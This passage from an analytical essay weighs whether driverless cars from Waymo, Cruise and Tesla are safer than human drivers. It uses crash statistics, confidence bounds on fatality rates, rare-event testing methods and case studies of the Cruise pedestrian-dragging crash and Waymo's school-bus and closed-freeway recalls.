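| Waymo, driverless pilot | September 2022 to August 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | March 2022 to August 2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless paid service | June 2022 to August 2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

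These rates are much higher than those of Teoh and colleagues because they include minor contacts. Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's cars or Uber's drivers. Waymo's lower rate in the same city suggests that the difficulty of San Francisco's streets does not explain Cruise's record, though the two fleets may have served different areas at different times of day.

The comparison with people is less certain. Cruise had to report every contact, while Uber's drivers probably did not report some minor ones. Cruise preferred a different benchmark of one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles, based on two studies of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. By that standard, even the rates in the table would make Cruise about as good as a human driver. Chen and Shladover thought the benchmark was probably too high, partly because it may have counted some crashes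 twice.

Cruise's injury record fits the argument about consistency better than its crash rate does. Two of its 44 crashes injured someone, a rate of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. About 24% of the Uber crashes involved an alleged injury, or 3.7 per million miles. Cruise's fleet may have hurt people no more often than human drivers did, even though it crashed four times as often. But two crashes are far too few to establish this, as the fleet's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.3 to 9.9 per million miles. Low speeds and driving mostly at night, when fewer people are about, may also have kept injuries down.

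The period also ends in August 2023, and that October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road. A crash rate based on 727,000 miles could not have shown how likely such a failure was. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars within weeks, so nobody can extend the comparison.

Teoh and colleagues also examined Cruise's crashes and judged that its car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of the reportable driverless ones, compared with 16% for Waymo. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no suitable mileage data.

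Tesla's robotaxis might also be a useful test, but there is too little public data on them. In July 2026 Tesla said that they had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). It is unclear which crashes Tesla would have counted as "notable".

Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds's November 2026 article *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reported in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* that four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver on board. We can conclude little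 from these counts without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

The pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its mileage. Even if that is right, the cause could be that the cars have become worse or that they have moved to harder streets. Joseph Young, a spokesman for IIHS, told Zipper that there was too little data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw conclusions.

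Missing details make the problem worse. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out part, and sometimes all, of nearly every crash account the researchers read. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same concern about federal records of deaths involving Tesla's partial automation.

### What mileage can prove about deaths

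Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to measure, because even human drivers cause so few per mile. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λ*n*)

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record is the one that would produce no deaths 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for λ gives

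λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound. A fleet with a higher death rate would have had at least a 95% chance of killing someone by then.

A fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the latest US figure of 1.02 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) and arrived at 275 million miles, based on an earlier death rate of 1.09. The required distance has since grown because American roads have become slightly safer.

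The rule also applies to less serious events. If Tesla's 380,000 miles included no police-reportable crashes, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles. That is nearly twice the human rate of 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues found, so even driving that distance without a crash could not show that Tesla's robotaxis were as safe as human drivers.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can also fail this test. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have only a 9% chance of driving 294 million miles without a death. If the rate were 82% lower, matching Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, the chance would be only 58%. A fleet that is modestly safer may therefore need far more than 294 million miles to demonstrate it.

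Waymo could not use the zero-death version of the rule anyway, because its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this gave Waymo a higher death rate than the average American driver. Two in 127 million miles is 1.6 per 100 million, while Zipper puts the American average at about one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million.

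But the two rates measure different things. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a death in a two-car collision counts once across both cars' miles. A fleet's rate includes the whole death but only the fleet's own miles. It is fairer to compare the fleet with the rate at which human drivers are involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, compared with Waymo's 1.6.

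Neither comparison proves much, because with two fatal crashes Waymo's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. Each additional fatal crash raises the upper bound, so a fleet needs to drive more miles to show that it is safer than human drivers.

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound after *n* miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
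|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 294 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 465 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 617 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 760 million | 352 million |

The choice of human benchmark changes the mileage needed for a comparison by a factor of about two. The national benchmark includes rural roads and freeways that Waymo's published record does not cover. The local benchmark excludes freeways but includes fast main roads that Waymo's cars may rarely use. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

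Deaths for which the automated car was not to blame are counted because the human benchmark also includes fatal crashes that someone else caused. Removing them only from Waymo's record would make it look safer than it is. It would be fair to remove them from both, but the human rate would then be lower, and a fleet would need more miles to show that its own was lower still. Leaving these deaths out would also ignore part of what makes a driver safe. In all 16 of the Chandler conflicts, someone else made the unexpected move, and a good response still prevented most of the crashes.

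The calculation assumes that the death rate stays constant, but software updates can change it. Koopman thinks companies should start counting miles again after each major update. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove roughly 16 million miles a month. At that pace, a single version of its software would need about a year and a half without a fatal crash to reach 294 million miles, and Waymo updates its software far more often. Combining miles from several versions gives a larger total but tests only the versions' average death rate.

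## Rare and unfamiliar situations

Crash records cover only the situations that a fleet has already encountered. An automated driver could handle all of those safely and still fail badly in a situation unlike anything in its training or testing. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, that any new failures automated drivers add do less total harm than human lapses.

### Koopman's two worlds

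How much testing helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000. In each world, a company drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem it finds.

| | Short-list world | Long-list world |
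|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found | Practically all 100 | About 995 of 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

If a kind of surprise turns up every *m* miles on average, the chance of never meeting it in *n* miles is e^(−*n*/*m*), by the same reasoning as for a fleet with no deaths. In the short-list world, *n*/*m* is 10, so the company has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing any given kind. In the long-list world, *n*/*m* is 0.01, so the company misses 99% of the kinds, and successfully fixing the nearly one thousand it does meet makes its car only 1% better.

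Both companies meet about 1,000 surprises, so the rate of surprises can't tell them which world they are in. The number of repeats can. In the short-list world each kind turns up about ten times, while in the long-list world almost every surprise is new. If *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once in *n* miles, then

rate of new surprises per mile ≈ *N*₁/*n*

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It works because the chance of meeting a kind exactly once is (*n*/*m*) · e^(−*n*/*m*), and dividing that by *n* gives the rate at which that kind should later turn up for the first time. In the long-list world *N*₁ is about 990, which gives one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, as in the table.

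A company could tell whether the list of possible surprises is short or long after 100 million miles, rather than a billion. It would have met about 100 surprises in either case. About 37 of them would be repeats if the list were short, and probably none would be if it were long.

Deciding whether a surprise counts as a repeat is difficult. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Engineers who filed both cases under "pedestrian beside stop sign" would record a repeat and might conclude that their list of surprises was nearly complete. A stricter rule would count a surprise as a repeat only if fixing the earlier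 one would have prevented it.

Koopman's example also assumes that every fix works. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, so a company can recognise a problem and still fail to fix it.

Outsiders rarely see enough detail to count repeats, but they can watch what happens as a fleet grows. Very rare events become visible then, as Squair (2018) points out in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*. The total number of incidents would rise with mileage whether the list of rare situations is short or long. The number of new kinds per million miles is more informative, because it should fall steadily if the list is short and barely change if it is long.

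Most crashes may not involve anything unusual. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This weakens the objection somewhat, though the remaining crashes could still do a large share of the harm. Koopman would call many of the ordinary-looking crashes edge cases too, because he uses the term for anything under-represented in the training data. By his definition, any mistake made without an equipment fault involves an edge case, so it is impossible to test whether edge cases cause most mistakes.

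### The curse of rarity

Rare dangers are hard to learn from even when they are in the data. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its settings. For each adjustment, the training program calculates a change from every example in a batch and averages the results. If only one example in a million involves danger, nearly every batch contains no dangerous examples.

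The ordinary examples do more than take up space. Let *Y* be the change that one example suggests to one setting, and let ρ be the share of examples that are safety-critical. Suppose that the changes suggested by ordinary examples average out to zero, so that they carry no information about danger. The useful signal, μ, then comes entirely from the critical examples. Writing E[*Y*²] for the average of *Y*², the variance per example is

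E[*Y*²] − μ²

If the program counted every ordinary example as zero, the signal would stay the same. Assuming that ordinary and critical examples suggest changes of similar size, the variance would fall to

ρ · E[*Y*²] − μ²

Without the ordinary examples, the variance is at most ρ times the original. When ρ is one in a million, including them therefore makes the variance at least a million times larger. Averaging over more examples reduces the variance in proportion, so with the ordinary examples included, the program would need at least a million times as many examples to estimate the change equally well.

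Liu and Feng say that these assumptions hold only approximately, mainly at the start of training. A network may also learn something useful about danger from ordinary driving, such as how quickly cars stop or how people move when they step off a kerb. The more it learns this way, the weaker the curse becomes. People seem to benefit from this, since they typically learn to drive in under 100 hours and meet few emergencies in that time.

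Learning from dangerous moments gets harder as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer of them. The shortage is especially severe in perception, where ordinary examples can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one. Liu and Feng report that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. In a 2022 draft of the same paper, they explain that a network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn from what went right.

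Liu and Feng argue that the rarity of dangerous events is itself the problem, whether or not their distribution has a long tail. Koopman's example suggests that the long tail matters too. When dangerous events are rare, a company must drive farther to find one, and finding it helps less with the next surprise if there are many different kinds.

### Finding rare events without waiting for them

One remedy is to search existing recordings for rare events. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo researchers describe a public collection of 4,021 short clips, with categories including debris, emergency vehicles and uniformed people directing traffic. They tested their search method on 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Software flagged 6,888 miles as possibly unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

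The researchers test a driving model by comparing the path it plans for the next five seconds with three paths that human raters have scored out of 10. Training a simple model on the clips raised its average score from 7.14 to 7.22. Using more cameras and sampling several possible paths raised it to 7.39. The best of the outside entries they describe in detail scored 7.99.

These averages are a poor measure of the worst failures. A plan far from all three rated paths still scores 4, even if it turns right when every rated path turns left. A model that scored 10 on 60% of clips and 4 on the rest would average 7.6. The test also never carries out the plan, so it can't show whether one mistake leads to another.

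A collection like this can include only past events that the search detects. These events are also much more common than Koopman's surprises. They account for about one mile in 3,300 (0.03%), whereas each kind of surprise in the long-list world occurs once in 100 billion miles.

Simulation can produce situations that the cameras have not recorded. Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates realistic camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. This should help if the generated scenes behave like real ones. But someone must still think of each event to simulate, and the most dangerous events may be ones that nobody has imagined.

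A search algorithm can look for failures without a person specifying each one. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle merged into its lane. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 simulations with random errors, the truck never crashed. They then trained two algorithms to find errors that would cause a crash. One caused crashes in 94.6% of 300 runs and the other in 3.1%.

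Neither percentage is a crash rate for real roads, because the algorithms were searching for crashes. The algorithm with the higher percentage mostly found crashes that required much less likely errors than those in the nine crashes the other algorithm found. The researchers judged that the planner could have avoided five of those nine.

The 2,000 uneventful runs show only that the crash probability is probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15% per merge, by the rule used earlier for deaths. This bound also depends on the error model, which the researchers chose as an upper limit on acceptable sensor error instead of measuring a real sensor. They studied only one kind of manoeuvre and did not compare the simulation with real driving.

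*Importance sampling* can estimate the real crash rate from a simulation that deliberately makes dangerous events more common. It compensates by giving each resulting crash less weight. If an event has probability *p* in real traffic and *q* in the simulation, a crash that follows it counts as *p*/*q* of a crash. For example, if drivers run a certain red light once in 10,000 approaches, but the simulation makes them do it once in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

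*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. About 3,500 simulated trips gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, ordinary random simulation would also have produced crashes quickly. The method is most valuable for much safer systems, which might otherwise take hundreds of millions of simulated miles to test.

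The trips also revealed failures that nobody had specified in advance. In one, another car edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. In another, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

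Autoware's main problem, however, was poor ordinary driving rather than rare surprises. In separate tests of basic skills, it hit a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk in 79% of cases. Its crash rate therefore reflects this weakness as well as the difficulty of rare situations, and can't be used to estimate how often Waymo's cars would fail.

Importance sampling gives the right answer only if the simulation uses the right probabilities. If drivers really ran that red light once in 1,000 approaches, the estimate for those crashes would be ten times too low. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the exact position of every road user, so they could not test whether it would fail to detect someone. Reweighting also cannot account for an event that never occurs in the simulation, such as one car throwing a pedestrian in front of another.

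### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car and left the scene. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then moved forward with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the other car before the impact. Exponent also concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the collision.

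Accounts of the car's braking differ. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car steered right and "braked aggressively". Exponent said, according to Carrier Management (2024), that the car slowed only marginally, a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian. Its left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

The software then made its most serious mistake, classifying a frontal collision with a person as a side collision. According to Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024), this happened because the software failed to locate the woman, most of whose body was out of the lidar's view, and misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

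The software chose what to do after a crash according to who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others. In this case the software recorded a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is often sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software applied this rule to a situation it had misunderstood. Because the error came from a flaw in the software rather than a lapse, consistency would have made it more likely to happen again. All 950 copies of the driverless software had the same flaw, and Cruise said its updated version would have kept the car still.

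The Cruise car's main weakness was its response after the impact. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, and in all five the car had tried to avoid it. A system can therefore react to pedestrians in the road and still fail when one is under the car.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fortune (2023). At one every 10 million miles, this flaw alone would cause ten such crashes per 100 million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes. If a quarter of the ten crashes were fatal, the flaw would cause about as many fatal crashes as human drivers have from all causes. At one every 100 million miles, the flaw would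 cause fewer fatal crashes than human drivers have, even if every such crash were fatal.

### The officer who disappeared from view

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control involved a much more ordinary situation. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November 2026 and then filed the recall that month.

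When a passing van hides an officer directing traffic, a human driver will normally assume the officer is still there, remember the last signal, and wait if unsure whether it still applies. To do the same, an automated driver must keep track of both the officer and the instruction while the van blocks its view.

Waymo's researchers had already listed uniformed people directing traffic in their collection of rare events a year earlier. The trouble seems to have come from the combination of an officer and a brief obstruction, both of which are common. Combinations like this make the long-list world more plausible. 1,000 ordinary street features can form nearly 500,000 pairs, although most of them don't call for any special response.

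### How well people handle surprises

Defenders of automated driving can reply that people also fail when something surprises them. In the Chandler simulations, even the attentive-driver model failed to prevent 6 of the 16 crashes. In the San Francisco crash, a human driver hit the pedestrian first and then fled.

But most of the Chandler conflicts were surprising only in their timing. A car turning left across another's path is a familiar danger, and a machine that reacts faster should handle it better. The objection is about situations where a driver first has to work out what is happening.

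Koopman describes once seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle while driving, and slowing down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. He could respond safely before he recognised the situation, because slowing down gave him time to understand it.

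Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that even a new 16-year-old driver can reason through situations they have never seen. But teenagers crash more often than most other drivers, so this ability doesn't make a driver safe overall. Neither Olson's argument nor Koopman's story shows how often people handle such situations well. Stories like Koopman's are probably also biased towards successes, because a driver who killed the dog would be less likely to offer the story as an example of common sense.

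People probably have an advantage over automated drivers in unfamiliar situations, but nobody has measured how large it is. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test both in the same unfamiliar scenes, chosen without knowing how either would perform.

### Noticing trouble and asking for help

An automated driver doesn't have to understand every surprise if it can recognise that something is wrong and then slow down, stop or contact remote staff. If surprises are of many different kinds, this could help far more than fixing them one at a time, because the same cautious response can work for thousands of kinds.

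Koopman sets out four conditions for remote help to work: the car must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and make no mistake that the car can't correct. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold 66% of the time (0.9⁴). About a third of unsafe surprises would remain, so their rate would fall from one per million miles to about one per 2.9 million. That is a much larger improvement than the 1% gained from a billion miles of testing.

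Deciding when to request remote help may be the hardest part of handling an unfamiliar situation. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in such situations. Software trained only on dry and wet roads, for example, might confidently treat a damp road as dry. Cruise's software similarly acted on a definite but wrong classification of the crash. A remote assistant could have told the car to stay still, but only if the car had waited for an answer.

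Engineers can add a separate monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs. *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings* describes adjusting such monitors to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch the dangerous cases, and these failures are too rare for engineers to measure how many it misses.

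False alarms also affect the people who answer the calls. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of surprises, which happen once per million miles, and raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. A fleet driving 16 million miles a month, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would make about 16,000 unnecessary calls and 14 necessary ones. A company could afford enough staff to answer them all, but an assistant who has approved a thousand harmless scenes in a row may easily approve a dangerous one.

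Remote help is also too slow for many emergencies. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or more to understand a complicated scene. The car can wait for an answer if it can safely stand still for that long, but it must respond without help if a pedestrian has just landed in front of it.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good response to uncertainty only where a stationary car is safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast freeway lane puts its passengers at risk, and one that blocks a fire engine can harm people elsewhere. Hard braking can also lead to a rear-end collision, as it did with Zoox's cars.

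Let *p* be the probability that the car has misunderstood the scene. Let *G* be the expected harm if it keeps going after a misunderstanding, and *S* the expected harm from stopping. If stopping prevents *G*, the car should stop when *p* · *G* is greater than *S*, or

*p* > *S*/*G*

No single level of caution suits every road. On a quiet street, stopping might do a thousandth as much harm as driving on in error, so the car should stop if there is more than a 0.1% chance that it has misunderstood the situation. In a fast lane, where stopping might do a fifth as much harm, the threshold would be 20%. These numbers are only illustrative.

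The rule fails if the software gets *p* wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the software has misunderstood a quiet street, but it estimates the chance at 0.01%. It will then keep going when it should stop, and will do so every time it makes the same estimate.

After the San Francisco crash, the Cruise car had stopped and only had to decide whether to move. Staying put would have blocked a lane and carried some risk of another collision, while moving could have killed anyone underneath. The software had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of the car just before the impact, and even a small chance that she was underneath should have kept the car from moving.

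### Whether surprises are too rare to matter

Unusual failures could also be so rare that they do less harm than the lapses that automation removes. Waymo's injury record supports this. Its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. If they mishandled one unfamiliar situation per million miles, injuring someone each time, that would offset only about a third of that difference. Waymo's rate already includes any injuries that such situations have caused so far.

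The margin is much smaller for fatal crashes. At one surprise per million miles, a fleet would meet 100 surprises in 100 million miles. Human drivers have 2.2 fatal crashes over that distance, so if just over 2% of the surprises led to fatal crashes, the fleet would match the human rate even if it had no other fatal crashes.

An automated driver with worse ordinary judgement would need to have even fewer fatal crashes from surprises to match human drivers. If lapses cause 30% of human drivers' 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, attentive people would have 1.54. An automated driver whose ordinary errors made it 1.3 times as likely as attentive people to have a fatal crash would have 2.0. That leaves 0.2 for surprises, so at one surprise per million miles, no more than one in 500 could be fatal. No fleet has yet driven far enough to show that it meets this standard.

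A company can reduce surprises by keeping its cars on familiar streets, but Waymo is expanding. It had opened its service to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026 and planned to start in London later that year. Koopman points out that good driving also depends on local habits, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which drivers turn left in front of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. A car might drive a billion miles in Phoenix without encountering such a turn.

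## Errors shared by a whole fleet

If one Waymo car mishandles a situation, every other car running the same software would probably mishandle it too. Consistency protects a fleet from lapses, but it also means that every vehicle applies a wrong rule every time.

Human drivers' errors are largely independent. A driver falling asleep in Ohio doesn't make a driver in Texas more likely to do the same. Some causes, such as black ice or New Year's Eve, affect many people at once, and drivers sometimes copy the car in front. But a software update can give thousands of automated cars the same new fault within a few weeks, which is faster than a bad habit spreads among human drivers.

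### What correlation does to the number of failures

Suppose each of *N* vehicles has a probability *p* of failing on a given day. Count a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, so that each vehicle's count has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of these *N* variances plus a covariance for every pair of vehicles, counted in both orders, which makes *N*(*N* − 1) further terms. If every pair has correlation ρ, each of those terms is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Adding everything up gives

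variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The correlation is 0 if the vehicles fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

Waymo's latest recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, so let *N* be 4,488. The values of *p* (0.001) and ρ (0 or 0.1) are only illustrative.

| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Variance | 4.5 | 2,016 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 45 |

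The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation ten times the average implies a very lopsided pattern. For example, no cars might fail on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, a shared trigger gives every car a 10% chance of failing, and about 450 fail together.

Identical software does not make ρ equal to 1, because the cars are in different places. An error shared by every car can cause failures scattered over months if each car encounters the trigger at a different time.

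### When the spread matters

Correlation between failures doesn't change their expected number, *Np*, because expected values add whether or not the failures are independent. If each failure does the same harm whether or not others occur with it, correlation doesn't change the expected harm either. The fourth premise concerns total harm, so shared errors would then be no worse for the argument than independent ones.

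But harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose a failure means a car stalls in the road, and a city's tow crews can clear 20 cars a day. If failures were independent, the crews would almost never fall behind. In the lopsided example, about 430 cars would be left in the road on one day in 100, and they might block a fire engine. The average number of stalled cars is the same in both cases. A shared failure can also force a company to withdraw its whole service, and some of its passengers may then drive themselves home tired or drunk.

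Correlation also makes a good record less informative. When ρ is 0.1, watching 4,488 cars for one day gives roughly as much information about *p* as watching 10 independent cars, because the correlation multiplies the variance by about 450. Adding more cars hardly helps, so the company has to watch for many days to learn how often the bad days come.

Shared failures matter most for deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 16 million miles a month would have a fatal crash roughly every three months. If a shared failure caused ten fatal crashes in a single night, that would be as many as human drivers would have in about 28 months over the same mileage. If such nights came once every 28 months on average, the fleet would be no safer than human drivers, even if it had no other fatal crashes. It would still have a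 65% chance of having no fatal crashes in a given year.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025 a software update created a new way for Waymo's fleet to break this rule. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the software already had features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. These caused no trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software could then treat a car waiting for a stopped bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. Driving on is sensible when a bus is trying to pull out, but not when it is letting children off.

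Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), this followed a video from Atlanta of a Waymo car going around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, when it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

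Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that on 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo it had recorded five violations since 5 November, when Waymo said in a letter that the updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the correction yet, because the rollout took until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) adds that the company considered its fixes sufficient.

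The violations continued after every car had the update. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 in all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of these later violations had a different cause from the original error. The software responded cautiously, but a person gave it the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus on a wide Austin street on the morning of 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a query to Waymo's remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one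 behind it, and nobody crashed.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a remedy had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA is keeping the total number confidential, as Bot Mutiny points out. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

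The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them much rarer, even though most of NHTSA's incidents came after it. The first known violation came only eight weeks before the rollout ended, while the query came almost 51 weeks after it ended. If the update had changed nothing and the incidents were spread evenly over the whole period, about 86% of them would have come after the rollout. If "most" means only just over half, the weekly rate fell by about 80%, or slightly less after allowing for school holidays.

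### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents were more tightly clustered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring 2026 incidents, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
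| 19 April | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after seven more cars entered closed lanes. In June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human. According to the filing, the software either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Unlike the school-bus error, this probably did not come from one bad update, because the recall covers a production period that began in March 2022.

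Waymo tried to address both causes. Its new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. Every car had the new software by 29 June. According to Waymo's filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, though Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

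On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company could show that they detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic in San Francisco. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

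Later that month Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes, along with a recall over officers directing traffic. The closed-lane recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so moving to a newer system had not removed the problem. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while the company worked on a permanent fix.

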